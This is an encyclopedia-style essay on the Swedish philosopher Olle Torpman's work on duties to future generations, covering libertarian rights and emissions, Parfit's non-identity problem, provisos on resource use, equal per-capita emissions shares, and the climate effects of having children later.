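# Olle Torpman on duties to future generations

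## Who Torpman is and why future people are a problem for ethics

Olle Torpman is a Swedish moral philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies, a research foundation in Stockholm. He writes mainly about climate change, especially what different moral and political theories require of people who emit greenhouse gases. Some of the carbon dioxide emitted today will stay in the air for thousands of years, so his work often raises the question of what present people owe to people who do not yet exist. Philosophers have found this question unexpectedly hard because the choices that make future conditions better or worse also affect who will be born. It is not obvious how anyone can complain about a choice without which they would never have existed.

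In his Stockholm University doctoral thesis, *Libertarianism and Climate Change*, Torpman (2016) recalls that until October 2013 he had little more than scattered notes on topics including moral uncertainty, utilitarianism and the climate, and the value of humanity's survival. That month he missed the train to a graduate course on libertarianism in Lund and decided to drop the course, but a colleague persuaded him by telephone to go after all. The course gave him his thesis subject, and he set aside the earlier topics, including humanity's survival. He doesn't say what he thought about that topic, so mentioning it is no evidence that he held any view on the long-term future. Jonas Olson and Gustaf Arrhenius supervised him at first. Arrhenius, a specialist in population ethics, later led a research programme on climate ethics and future generations. Björn Eriksson and Torbjörn Tännsjö supervised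 the thesis through to its defence in May 2016.

According to his profile at the Institute for Futures Studies, Torpman worked from 2018 to 2021 as an assistant professor at the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, where his field included environmental and animal ethics. He has published a textbook on environmental ethics and served as an expert for Miljömålsberedningen, the Swedish committee on environmental objectives. Since 2024 he has led a project at the institute on conservatism and the transition away from fossil fuels.

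### Working out a theory without endorsing it

Torpman usually takes a moral theory as given and asks what follows from it. In the thesis, Torpman explains why this is needed. Climate science can describe what various policies would bring about, but a conclusion about what anyone should do also requires a moral principle. People disagree about the principles, and they also make mistakes in applying the ones they hold. Torpman mostly works on these mistakes in application.

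His first case was libertarianism, which he treats as a moral theory, not a party programme. On this theory, each person owns their own body and mind, and an act is permissible if and only if it violates nobody's rights. Libertarian writers on climate policy have often recommended doing little or nothing. Torpman argues that their own premises support the opposite conclusion, because many emissions affect other people's bodies and property without their consent. In the institute's interview *Climate policies for conservatives*, he argues similarly that liberalism requires limits on emissions, because a principle of freedom forbids infringing the freedom of others and large emissions do infringe it.

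An argument of this kind can persuade an opponent who would never accept a utilitarian premise. The conclusion that libertarianism requires us to cut emissions is conditional, though, and is not Torpman's own reason for cutting them. In the closing chapter of his thesis, he grants that libertarianism agrees with the common intuition that causing climate change is wrong, but doubts that it explains the intuition better than its rivals do. If everyone became equally rich and produced equal amounts of luxury emissions, then on his reading of the theory people would implicitly consent to one another's emissions. Unless explicit dissent could override that consent, nobody would act wrongly, even though the climate would be in more trouble than it is now. The theory also has difficulty permitting people to breathe out, because it counts stray greenhouse gas molecules as trespass. Torpman thinks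 its plausibility is also threatened because the protection it offers future generations depends on facts that could easily have been different. He does not claim to have refuted libertarianism, which would require testing it on other subjects and against other theories. He suggests that respect for rights may be one moral principle among several.

He does sometimes defend a principle himself. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists a 2014 paper he co-wrote defending "My Favourite Theory", the rule that a person unsure about ethics should choose an option permitted by the moral theory they find most credible. Anyone who follows that rule needs to know what each theory permits, and the thesis tries to supply that kind of knowledge.

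### Depletion and Conservation

The weakness Torpman finds in libertarianism's treatment of future generations comes from a puzzle that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), begins with the fact that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm cell. If your parents had conceived their child a month or more earlier or later than they did, that child would have grown from different cells, and you would never have existed. Parfit claims only that this is true, not that it must be, so that people with quite different theories of personal identity can agree to it.

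Small changes can alter the timing of conception. A new transport policy affects where people work, whom they meet and which evenings they come home late. Parfit asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Torpman writes that his grandparents would almost certainly never have met if the car had not reached the Swedish market when it did, and that his parents' meeting probably depended on when Stockholm built its subway. The effect can be large even over a few decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births, most of which would very probably not have happened without it. These differences spread with each generation. Parfit thinks we can plausibly assume that, one or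 two centuries after a community chose between two major policies, it would contain nobody who would also have been born under the other policy.

A hypothetical community must choose between using up certain resources (Depletion) and saving them (Conservation). If it chooses Depletion, the quality of life will be slightly higher for the next two centuries than under Conservation. For many centuries after that, it will be much lower, because people will have to find substitutes for the used-up resources.

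Depletion seems clearly objectionable, but it is hard to find anyone for whom it is worse. People in the first two centuries gain a little. Those who come later live less well than people would have lived under Conservation, but those would have been different people. The inhabitants of the depleted world would never have existed under Conservation, and Parfit stipulates that their lives are worth living. Philosophers disagree about whether causing someone to exist can benefit that person. If it can, Depletion has benefited these people, and if it cannot, Depletion has still not left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Most people who think about the case nevertheless believe there is a moral reason against Depletion. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying what that reason is.

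Future people pose a problem for ethics because our choices can affect who will exist, not because those people live long after us. Parfit imagines someone leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. If the same child would have walked there anyway, the person who left the glass has harmed that child in the ordinary way, despite the delay. Climate policy resembles Depletion more than it resembles the glass case. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, a draft he submitted the day before he died, Parfit (2017) describes a society that picks a cheaper energy policy and so causes floods, droughts and heat waves that kill many people some centuries later. The policy was not worse even for those people, because without it they would never have lived.

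### Wrongs that need a victim

The case is awkward for any theory that accepts the person-affecting restriction, the claim that an act is wrong only if it wrongs some particular person. Torpman observes that libertarianism is committed to this restriction because it holds that an act is wrong only if it violates somebody's rights. Anyone who thinks an act can be wrong only if some individual has a complaint against it is also committed to the restriction.

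One reply is that an act can violate a person's rights without making that person worse off overall, so perhaps the inhabitants of the depleted world have a right to something their predecessors took, such as opportunities equal to those of other generations. Parfit gives this reply limited credit. Nobody could have fulfilled such a right for these people, because the only alternative was that they would not exist. One might answer that it is wrong to bring people into existence with rights that nobody can fulfil. Parfit responds with the example of a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been fourteen when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive and did not think she had wronged him. If he had a right to a better start, he waived it, and the people of the depleted world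 might waive theirs too.

In Torpman's libertarian version, consent removes the wrong, because future people who are content with their lives would reasonably consent to the choices that led to their existence. This step is open to question. A man whose parents met as refugees can be glad that he exists and still condemn the war that displaced them, but he would struggle to show that the war wronged *him*, as the restriction requires. Parfit concedes that not everyone would waive their rights, so an appeal to rights may provide some objection when later generations end up no better off than we are but worse off than the generations on either side of them. He thinks it provides none when they end up far better off than we are but less well off than other people would have been under Conservation.

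In a 2017 paper, Parfit argues more directly that we can't explain what is wrong with such choices by looking for a victim. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that is painless until it kills at forty. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think Sarah may have her child but Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare does not wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. Whatever is wrong with Clare's choice must therefore concern the other child she could have had, whom she cannot have wronged because that child never exists.

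David Boonin, as Parfit reports him, keeps the restriction and accepts the consequences. He holds that an act that is worse for nobody is never wrong, even when it makes things go much worse, and compares it to not giving a small sum that would save a distant child. Boonin admits that this is hard to accept when a risky energy policy kills tens of thousands of people five centuries later, but he considers the other solutions no better. Parfit replies that saving the child costs the agent money, and that choosing the worse option looks plainly wrong when the better one would burden nobody and violate no rights.

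Boonin's position also shows that someone can accept a claim about outcomes without accepting the corresponding claim about acts, since he agrees that some outcomes are worse without being worse for anyone. Krister Bykvist argues for the same view of outcomes on separate grounds in a paper in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen 2020). Creating a very unhappy person makes the world worse, other things being equal, but it does not seem right to say that existing is worse for her than not existing, which would imply that she would have been better off if she had never existed.

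### The no-difference view

Parfit himself concluded that non-identity should not change anyone's mind about Depletion. He holds that the objection to lowering the quality of life for centuries is just as strong as it would be if the same people were going to live under either policy. He calls this the no-difference view.

He supports it with a case about two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. The first tests pregnant women for a condition that would give their child a handicap, and treats it. The second tests women before they conceive for an untreatable condition that would have the same effect but disappears within two months, and advises those who have it to wait. Each programme would mean a thousand fewer handicapped births a year. If the government cancels the pregnancy tests, a thousand children a year will have a handicap that they could have been born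 without. If it cancels the other tests, the thousand handicapped children will exist only because of that decision. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. He reasons that, if the children never learn which group they are in, neither group is worse off than the other, and the first would merely have been luckier if the government had chosen to help them. This is persuasive if what matters is how well off people are. Someone who thinks morality is about answering complaints will reply that only the first group has one, and will not think the case settles much.

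Opinion has stayed divided. Parfit at first expected most people to accept the no-difference view, but by 2017 he acknowledged that they had not. Many hold what he calls a two-tier view, on which there is a reason to avoid bad effects of this kind, but a weaker one than if the effects were worse for the people who suffer them. Parfit also changed how he defended his own position. In 1984 he relied on the impersonal principle that if two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. He later thought it a bad mistake to have given up on explanations in terms of what is good for people. He now argued that existing with a good life benefits a person, and that Depletion is worse because it benefits the people it creates less than Conservation would have benefited the different people it would have created. Torpman holds that libertarians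 cannot accept the no-difference view, because it treats one person as a stand-in for another.

### Who has moral standing

A simpler reason for thinking that we cannot wrong future people is that they do not exist. Richard De George argued in 1981 that future generations cannot now be the bearers of anything, including rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that they need not have rights now. They will have rights later, determined by their interests at that time, and what we do today can damage those interests.

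The dispute is about which people have direct moral standing, meaning that morality takes account of them for their own sake. Presentists hold that only people alive now have it, while actualists extend it to everyone who ever actually lives, including people not yet born. Torpman points out that the person-affecting restriction is compatible with either view, so a libertarian need not be a presentist. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses the same two labels for views about whose welfare counts. Thornley also discusses necessitarianism, a narrower view than actualism, on which only people who will exist whatever we choose count fully.

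Actualism refutes De George's argument but does not solve the non-identity problem. If the community chooses Depletion, the people of the depleted world are actual and have full standing, but they still have no obvious complaint. The people who would have flourished under Conservation never become actual, so they have no standing, even though on Parfit's account the case against Depletion depends on the lives they could have had.

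### Three points of disagreement

Much of the disagreement about duties to the future comes down to three questions, one of which is whether present people can wrong future people at all. The non-identity problem is one reason for doubt, and a theory of rights provides another. Some philosophers, among them the libertarian Hillel Steiner, hold that having a right means being able to demand or waive its enforcement against the person who has the duty, and people who live centuries from now can't do either to us. On the rival theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a right protects its holder's interests, whether or not the holder has any power over the person with the duty.

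If we have such duties, we may owe them either to particular people or to whoever turns out to exist. Everyday language hides this difference. "It will be worse for her child if she has it now" sounds like a remark about one child, but when waiting would mean having a different child, it can only mean that whoever is her child will have a worse life. Parfit compares this to a general who always makes his the winning side, either by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. A duty to whoever exists avoids the non-identity problem because the duty is the same whichever people come to hold the claim. But a breach of such a duty may have no particular victim.

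The remaining disagreement is about whether additional lives count in favour of an outcome. Depletion does not test this, since the two futures could contain equally many people. *Population axiology*, Greaves's survey of theories that rank outcomes with different populations, describes the opposing intuitions. Some people think that a life worth living is a good thing, and that more such lives are better. Others agree with the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Thornley uses an example to show how much can depend on the answer. If a donor gave $4,500 to a malaria charity, it would save a child who would live another seventy good years. If the donor gave the same sum to an organisation that works against nuclear war, it would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion, and survival would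 allow a hundred quadrillion further lives of seventy years each. The expected gain from the second donation is seven hundred years of good life, ten times that of the first, but almost all of it would go to people who might never exist. A donor who gives no weight to additional lives could therefore accept these figures and still choose the malaria charity.

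## Whether future people have rights against us under libertarianism

### How emissions violate rights

Under libertarianism, people own themselves in the way someone can legally own a bicycle. They may use their own bodies and minds, stop others from using them, and demand compensation from anyone who uses them without permission. They can acquire similar rights over external things such as land and minerals. These rights are all fundamentally negative, so they require others to leave a person alone but not to help. Libertarians call the rule against violating them the non-aggression principle.

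Under libertarianism, a violation of rights requires a boundary-crossing, which is an effect on another person's body or property. On the strict reading that Torpman adopts, any physical effect of a person's action counts, even a single molecule. Gas from a volcano does not count, because a volcano is not an agent. A boundary-crossing without consent is an infringement, and an infringement without a justification is a violation. Harm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a violation. A burglar who slips in and out of a house unnoticed violates the owner's rights even if he does no harm. A boxer who hurts his opponent in the ring violates no right, because the opponent consented to the fight.

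In *Libertarianism, Climate Change, and Individual Responsibility*, Torpman (2021) applies these definitions to one person's emissions. It is difficult to show that these emissions harm anyone, because much of the damage occurs only when everyone's emissions together push the climate past some threshold. But greenhouse gases spread quickly and touch other people, so they cross boundaries whether or not they do harm. Some libertarians have tried to narrow the definition of a boundary crossing. Murray Rothbard excluded gases that nobody can sense, and Torpman replies that this test would also excuse molesting someone who sleeps through it. Another proposal counts only effects that restrict what a person can do, but this would excuse taking someone's car for a short ride and returning it before the owner misses it.

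Consent makes many boundary-crossings acceptable. On Torpman's account, someone who freely and knowingly does a certain kind of act implicitly permits others to do the same. Everyone emits something by eating and breathing, so everyone consents to subsistence emissions, which are those required for basic needs. People who emit little have not consented to others' luxury emissions, which are those beyond basic needs. Luxury emissions are avoidable, and emitters cannot compensate victims who have died or whom they cannot identify. Fully offsetting luxury emissions might remove people's reasons for objecting, but most emitters do not do this. Torpman concludes that luxury emissions violate the rights of people alive today. He leaves future people aside in the article but devotes half a chapter of the thesis to them.

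### Consent from people who do not yet exist

If everyone who ever lives has moral standing, the delay between an act and its effect on someone makes no difference to whether the act violates that person's rights. Torpman imagines someone throwing radioactive waste into the ocean. If another person comes into contact with it thousands of years later, the thrower has violated that person's rights. Some of our carbon dioxide will last as long, so people in the distant future would seem to have the same complaint about our luxury emissions.

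In Torpman's argument, the non-identity problem affects libertarian rights through consent, although it is usually a problem about harm and these rights do not depend on harm. He takes future people who are content with their lives to consent implicitly to the choices that led to their existence. If some of them object anyway, he holds that their dependence on those choices invalidates the objection. On this view, our emissions cross future people's boundaries but do not infringe their rights.

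Most of the chapter's conclusion depends on this step, which fits badly with the thesis's earlier account of consent. Torpman says there that only actual consent matters, whether explicit or implicit, and that consent a person would give under better conditions does not count. He adds that conduct amounts to implicit consent only if the person knows what she is doing. But being glad to be alive is not conduct, and a woman born in 2400 may never have heard of the power stations to which she owes her existence. To say that she would reasonably accept them is to say how she would answer if asked, which is hypothetical consent.

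Overriding a future person's explicit objection is even harder to defend. In his closing chapter, Torpman says that living people's objections to emissions are valid even if the climate effects they fear never occur. If a living person's objection can be valid when it is based on a mistaken prediction, it is unclear why a future person's objection should be invalid because she likes being alive.

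Her approval also comes too late. Torpman denies that people may cross a boundary without consent as long as they pay compensation afterwards, because compensation repairs a violation but does not make it permissible. Later gratitude does not seem to make it permissible either. A surgeon who operates on a patient despite his refusal may save his life and later receive his thanks, but on libertarian principles she still had no right to operate.

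Parfit suggests that people who are glad to exist waive their rights. This may explain why they cannot demand compensation, but it does not show that the act was permissible at the time. Campos, in *The Rights of Future Persons Under Attack*, restates Parfit's other objection, that nobody could have respected these people's rights without preventing their existence. This objection is a serious problem for a right to be given something, but less serious for a right against interference, because people can avoid violating that right by not emitting, and nobody is then left with an unmet claim.

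Berkey, in *Human rights, harm, and climate change mitigation*, accepts that people can have complaints about an act even if they owe their existence to it and their lives are worth living. If he is right, libertarianism protects future people much more than Torpman allows, because their contentment would no longer cancel their complaints. The protection might even be too broad, since almost anything we build or burn will eventually affect someone's body, if only slightly.

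A footnote in the thesis suggests another way to support Torpman's conclusion. Libertarians have an unsolved problem with people who can neither consent nor dissent to what affects them, as in some medical cases. Peter Vallentyne, a left-libertarian philosopher, proposes taking such people's interests into account, with lower priority than anyone's choices. Torpman sets the proposal aside because most people affected by our emissions can consent or dissent. That is true of the living, but not of people born centuries from now. If interests could replace consent, the fact that a future person has a good life might be relevant to whether our emissions were permissible. But a libertarian who says this has given up the claim that only a person's actual choices can permit others to cross her boundaries.

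### Escapes that Torpman rejects

Torpman considers several ways of protecting future people despite the non-identity problem. He rejects the no-difference view because it ignores the separateness of persons. He also rejects a positive right to an unpolluted environment, because it would oblige others to provide that environment, and people who fully own themselves have no such duty unless they have taken it on or have wronged someone.

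The philosopher John Broome proposes looking at individuals instead of whole generations. The emissions of a government or a generation may change who is born, but if you alone cut yours, most people in the world would be the same people for a long time. Those people would have existed without your emissions, so they can object to them. Torpman finds the factual claim fairly plausible but sees two problems with the proposal. First, it implies that a Sunday drive may be wrong because its effects are too small to change who is born, while a nation's coal plants may be permissible because their effects are large enough. Second, it misdescribes why people object to one person's emissions. They object because everyone's emissions together have bad results, and for many future people those results include their own existence.

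The comparison with coal plants weakens Broome's argument less than it seems to. Libertarians do not recognise nations as moral agents separate from their members. The emissions of a nation's coal plants come from the acts of many people, and some of those acts may have effects as small as the drive's. Broome's argument could condemn each of them. A better reason to doubt his claim is that the timing of conception changes so easily. A driver who delays another motorist by a minute may change who is born. Such changes accumulate, so the claim becomes less reliable the further ahead we look.

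### The complaints that survive

Torpman thinks two groups of future people can still complain. One consists of people who will be born whatever we choose, such as some people in the near future or members of indigenous communities cut off from the rest of the world. He argues that greenhouse gases cross these people's boundaries before floods and heatwaves reach them, and without affecting their reproductive choices. He counts this as an infringement because they have not consented. This is his reply to the objection that a community isolated enough for climate policy not to change its births would not notice climate change either, and so would have nothing to complain about. He admits that the group may be very small, because even the arrival of mobile phones would probably change which children are born.

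One such person is enough, because the non-aggression principle does not weigh one person's rights against benefits to others. If a luxury emission violates the rights of a single islander in 2150, it is impermissible however many people gain from it. The prohibition also protects everyone else who would have suffered from that emission, but only because the islander happens to exist.

The other group consists of people whose lives are not worth living because of climate change. They would not have existed without our choices, but they do not welcome their existence, so nothing implies that they consent. Torpman says that they may prefer never having come into existence. He therefore does not need to claim that existing is worse for them than not existing, a claim Bykvist disputes. To the objection that these people should blame their parents, Torpman replies that they can complain about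 both their parents and us, because their parents are responsible for bringing them into the world but not for its state.

The libertarian case against luxury emissions does not depend on either group. Torpman points out that climate change already affects living people, and that children born today will experience some of its major effects. The two groups matter most when all the effects of an act come late. Suppose that we seal toxic waste in a vault that will leak in five hundred years. The waste crosses nobody's boundary now, and by the time it leaks, the birth of everyone alive may have depended on our choices. If they are all content with life, Torpman's account gives none of them a rights-based complaint about the leak, even if it kills some of them.

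Berkey finds a similar gap in the work of Simon Caney, who bases the duty to limit climate change on human rights to life, health and subsistence. Suppose a modest effort would prevent any further deaths, serious illness or lack of necessities, but would leave billions of people living only a little above subsistence. A larger effort would lead to different people being born, who would live about as well as we do. Berkey thinks we clearly ought to make the larger effort, but the modest one would violate none of the rights on Caney's list. The complaints that remain on Torpman's view cover even less, since someone content with her life has no complaint about a climate disaster that kills her unless she would have existed anyway.

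### What must be left for others

Future people may do better under the provisos, the limits that many libertarians place on taking unowned resources. Torpman doubts that emitters can come to own the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, because they do not intend to take it, but he thinks they can still use more of it than a proviso allows. John Locke required people to leave "enough, and as good" for others, which Torpman takes to mean enough for a fairly comfortable life. Left-libertarians require equality, either in the value of the resources each person may take or in opportunities for well-being. If the atmosphere can absorb eleven billion tonnes a year and the population settles at eleven billion, an equal share is about one tonne per person per year. Robert Nozick required only that taking a resource leave nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, and the most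 radical right-libertarians accept no proviso.

Nozick's proviso gives future people little protection, because it compares a person's situation with the life that the same person would otherwise have had. Most people in a depleted world would otherwise have had no life at all. The Lockean and left-libertarian provisos don't require this comparison, because they set a share for each person, whoever that person turns out to be. The left-libertarian Michael Otsuka holds that every generation must have at least as great an opportunity to own resources as the first generation had.

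Left-libertarians allow people to take more than their share if they compensate those left with less, and economists expect future people to be richer than we are. Future people might well prefer a world with a damaged environment and advanced technology to one with untouched nature and few other resources. Torpman answers that our emissions will cause some people to die young, before they can enjoy this wealth. He adds that compensation must go to particular people, most of whom would not exist if we had removed the causes of climate change. The first answer is stronger. If the proviso protects whoever exists, it is unclear why we could not also compensate whoever exists, perhaps through a fund for each new generation. But such a fund would not help people who die before they can benefit from it.

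Rejecting the no-difference view is consistent with relying on duties to whoever exists. The no-difference view counts it against Depletion that *other* people would have lived better lives. An egalitarian proviso gives each actual person a claim to a share, regardless of how other possible people would have fared. Berkey imagines Joe, whose life is good but falls a little short of some standard, and Jane, who could have existed instead and would have met it. He argues that if Joe can complain only because Jane could have existed, the complaint is not really on Joe's own behalf. The egalitarian proviso avoids this objection because Joe's claim to an equal share does not depend on whether Jane could have existed.

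Consent is the harder problem for the provisos. In the thesis, Torpman argues that breaching a proviso violates someone's rights, either because people own the world jointly or because those left with too little have a right to compensation. A person can waive either kind of right. If people who are content with their lives thereby consent to emissions that touch their bodies, they should also count as consenting to the loss of their share. The provisos don't compare a person's life with another life, but this doesn't solve the problem, because boundary-crossing doesn't involve that comparison either. Torpman mentions another reading, on which the proviso is a separate rule that can make an act wrong without violating anyone's rights. But then an act could be wrong without wronging anyone, which contradicts the person-affecting restriction. He seems to have to give up either implied consent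 or the special protection he finds in the provisos.

### A utilitarian proviso

In *Mid-Libertarianism and the Utilitarian Proviso*, Torpman (2021) defends his own theory, which would have different implications. On this theory, people own themselves, but nobody has basic moral rights over external resources. Anyone who uses such resources must use them to produce as much utility as possible without violating rights. You may therefore take my boat without asking in order to rescue drowning children. Someone who makes less than the best use of a resource can make up the difference, for instance by doing charity work or donating a kidney. Someone who uses no external resources is free to do nothing.

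Torpman does not mention future generations in this article. But oil and the atmosphere are external resources, so the theory would seem to require using them in whatever way has the best results over time. If those results include the welfare of everyone who will live, choosing Depletion could be wrong even though it wrongs nobody in particular. This protection would not depend on consent or on whether our choices affect who will exist. How much it would require depends on whether additional good lives add to utility, and Torpman does not say what utility is or how to count it across different populations. The theory also departs from the person-affecting restriction, because it requires right actions to make the best use of resources as well as respect rights. Block (2022) replies in *Mid-Libertarianism* that ordinary libertarianism withstands Torpman's criticisms and that the new theory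 has problems of its own.

### Inherited wealth and past emissions

Torpman argues that the present rich owe something for their ancestors' emissions because of what they have inherited, even though libertarians hold that no one starts out with a duty to correct other people's wrongs. Past emitters used more of the atmosphere than the provisos allowed. Their ignorance of the climate does not make that use legitimate, since libertarians hold people responsible for effects they did not foresee. At most, it might affect how much we should blame them.

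Benefiting from a past wrong is not enough to create a duty. Many poor people also owe their existence to past emissions, and Torpman does not think they must pay for them. He gives the example of a thief who bakes a cake with stolen fruit and gives it to a friend, who is so pleased that she gives some money to a poor neighbour. Both the friend and the neighbour have benefited from the theft, but only the friend holds something made from stolen goods. She is not guilty of the theft, but her ownership of the cake is still defective. Torpman thinks much of the wealth of today's rich is like the cake, because it comes from industries that overused the atmosphere.

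Most of the people whom those emissions first affected are dead, so nobody can compensate them. But the present rich can return the resource to common use by replanting forests and removing greenhouse gases from the air. They must do this in addition to ending or offsetting their own luxury emissions. Future people would benefit from the clean-up, but the duty does not depend on their having a claim to it.

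The comparison with the cake is imperfect because fruit is an ingredient, whereas a factory uses the atmosphere as a place to dump waste. Another of Torpman's examples fits better. He thinks that if I steal your hammer and build a house with it, the house is partly yours, even though the hammer is not part of it.

How far back the duty reaches is also uncertain. In his later article, Torpman says that the first industrialists did not themselves cause climate change, because humanity had not yet used up the amount of carbon the climate could tolerate. If a proviso forbids only emissions made after that point, much early industrial wealth was not acquired by overusing the atmosphere. In the thesis he objects to drawing the line there, since someone who took a little just after the limit would be guilty but someone who took a great deal just before it would not. An equal-share proviso avoids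 this because it limits what each person may take, regardless of what others have already taken. Under it, an early factory owner could have exceeded his share long before humanity reached the limit. Working out how much any living person owes would still require tracing their wealth back to particular past emissions, which Torpman does not attempt.

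## How many children to have, when, and who answers for their emissions

### Equal shares of the atmosphere

Torpman also defends equal shares of the atmosphere on grounds that do not depend on the left-libertarian proviso. Emissions egalitarianism is the view that everyone is entitled to an equal share of the greenhouse gases the atmosphere can safely absorb. John Broome argues that we should divide this resource equally because nobody has a stronger claim to it than anyone else. The shares are permits that holders may sell, so people with equal permits can still emit different amounts.

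Equal shares is one of the few principles that Torpman himself defends. In 2019 he answered several critics, including the philosopher Simon Caney and the legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach, who doubted that any general moral theory supports it. Torpman thinks several do. Utilitarians can support equal shares because an extra emissions permit usually does more good for someone who has few of them, and Peter Singer adds that governments would find such a simple rule easier to agree on. People choosing a rule without knowing their own place in the world would also choose equal shares, to avoid ending up with the smallest one.

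These arguments support equal shares less strongly than they seem to. People differ in how much they gain from a permit, so a well-informed utilitarian would not divide permits equally. Torpman replies that nobody has the information to tailor permits to individuals, and that money is a better tool for correcting inequality. His reply makes equal shares a reasonable default for utilitarians, but their theory doesn't require them. The cake example assumes that everyone wants as much as they can get, and it doesn't show how to divide the cake when some people are much hungrier than others. Torpman admits that none of his fairness arguments is conclusive, and that other rules might pass some of the same tests.

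Caney's main objection is that there is no reason to give emissions their own rule, separate from poverty, health and everything else that matters to justice. In his chapter in *Global Climate Justice* (edited by Corvino and Andina, 2023), Torpman accepts that the principle is "isolationist" in this sense, but replies that other principles can deal with other injustices and that negotiators will find it easier to settle one issue at a time. He also points out that other goods cannot replace all emissions, since nobody can live without breathing and eating. This supports guaranteeing everyone a minimum, but it does not show that shares above the minimum should be equal. McLaughlin's *Global egalitarianism and climate change* (2024) also defends equal shares against the view that they should follow from a general theory of distributive justice.

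Another objection is that some people have already used much of the emissions budget. Torpman therefore prefers a version that counts past emissions, so that countries with a history of high emissions receive fewer permits until the totals balance. Bangladeshis, who emit about half a tonne each per year, would receive more permits than they need and could sell the rest. This partly answers the objection about needs, because most poor countries have emitted little. A country that emitted a great deal and stayed poor would not receive extra permits, and Torpman leaves its case to other principles.

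Torpman does not set aside a share for people who are not yet born. In the chapter, states receive permits in proportion to their number of citizens, so future people would presumably start to count at birth. This seems harmless if, as Torpman believes, natural sinks such as forests and oceans renew the eleven-billion-tonne budget every year, because each generation would then have its own to divide. But the rule gives states no incentive to slow population growth, since more citizens bring more permits. Torpman raises this worry and replies that climate treaties are agreements between states and that giving permits directly to individuals would be impractical. Under either reply, a growing state still gains permits. Fixing each state's allocation in advance from population forecasts would prevent this, because a state that grew faster than expected would get no extra permits.

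### Having children later

If people share a yearly emissions budget, each person's share depends on how many people are alive at once. In 2021 Torpman pointed out that this number depends on when people have children as well as how many they have. He imagines two worlds in which everyone lives to ninety and emits the same amount, and each couple has two children. In World 1 people have their children at twenty-two and a half, a quarter of the way through life, so four generations are alive at any time. In World 2 they have them at thirty, a third of the way through, so three generations are alive at any time. With a billion people in each generation, World 1 settles at four billion people and World 2 at three billion. An equal share of a budget of eleven billion tonnes would be 2.75 tonnes a year in World 1 and about 3.7 in World 2.

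Torpman concludes that, for the climate, having more children later may be better than having fewer children earlier. This can be true for a while, but not indefinitely, because delay lowers the population only once, while having more children than replacement requires raises it in every generation. If couples in World 2 had 2.1 children on average instead of two, their population would grow by 5 per cent every thirty years and would overtake World 1's after about 180 years.

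The most serious objection comes from Hilary Greaves's work on climate change and optimum population. Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide humanity ever emits, not on how much it emits in a given year. Having children later spreads the same people over a longer period, and if each person emits the same amount, the total doesn't change.

Torpman's first reply is that natural sinks absorb a certain amount each year, so they absorb more of the same total when it is emitted more slowly. Suppose each person emits five tonnes a year and both worlds eventually emit 600 billion tonnes. World 1 takes thirty years, so the sinks absorb 330 billion tonnes and leave 270 billion in the air. World 2 takes forty years, so the sinks absorb 440 billion and leave 160 billion. On this account, the same emissions do much less damage in World 2.

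Climate science does not support this picture for carbon dioxide. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) found that warming rises almost in proportion to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, largely regardless of how fast people emit them. Its best estimate is 0.45°C per thousand billion tonnes, so both worlds would warm by about 0.27°C. The sinks currently take up more than half of humanity's carbon dioxide because the air holds more of the gas than the land and oceans are in balance with, and they would go on absorbing it for a long time if emissions stopped. The resulting fall in carbon dioxide would roughly cancel the warming still to come as the oceans slowly heat up. If people instead kept emitting as much as the sinks absorb, the concentration would stay level and that warming would occur. Eleven billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year is therefore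 not a safe allowance, and at the IPCC's best estimate it would add about 0.5°C per century.

The reply works better for methane, which mostly breaks down within a couple of decades. Steady methane emissions lead to a roughly steady amount in the air, so a world with a quarter fewer people alive at once would have less methane-driven warming. Torpman notes that slower warming also gives people more time to adapt and to invent cleaner technology. He considers whether a larger population would produce more inventors, but points out that newborns need twenty or thirty years to become researchers, and that many people already alive lack a good education.

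His other reply survives the objection. If humanity will exist only until some fixed date, fewer people will live before that date when generations are further apart. Over nine hundred years, World 1 would have forty generations and World 2 thirty, so World 2 would have ten billion fewer people and would avoid their emissions. The argument now depends on some people never existing, rather than on spreading the same people out. Torpman sets aside the value of those lives, and acknowledges that World 1 might be better overall if its extra people flourished despite climate change, or worse if they suffered.

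The date when societies stop adding carbon dioxide to the air is nearer and matters more in practice. If a couple waits seven and a half years, their child will spend more of her life in a cleaner economy. Torpman says that having children later remains relevant after the coming decades because humanity must keep its emissions low. But if emissions per person reach zero, the number of people alive makes no difference to warming, and if they only become low, carbon dioxide keeps accumulating whether or not people delay having children.

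The same science makes it much harder for emissions egalitarians to decide what share unborn people should get. For carbon dioxide, people are dividing a limited total rather than a yearly allowance. The IPCC estimated that from the start of 2020 humanity could emit another 1,150 billion tonnes and still have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Divided among eight billion people, that is about 144 tonnes each for the rest of their lives. This leaves nothing for anyone born later, so any share for later generations has to come out of the shares of the living. The idea that nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else seems to favour including future people, but an egalitarian then has to decide how many of them to count and how long they will need to emit.

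### Policies to limit births

Even a good climate reason for fewer or later births would not show that a government may act on it. Andersson, Brandstedt and Torpman (2021), in *Review article*, ask whether any ethical theory can justify policies that limit population. They classify such policies by how coercive they are, whether they treat a smaller population as an end or a means, and whether they target one area or the whole world. Compulsory sterilisation is at the coercive end, while international efforts to improve schooling are global and noncoercive. Immigration limits count as local, although they mostly change where people live rather than how many there are.

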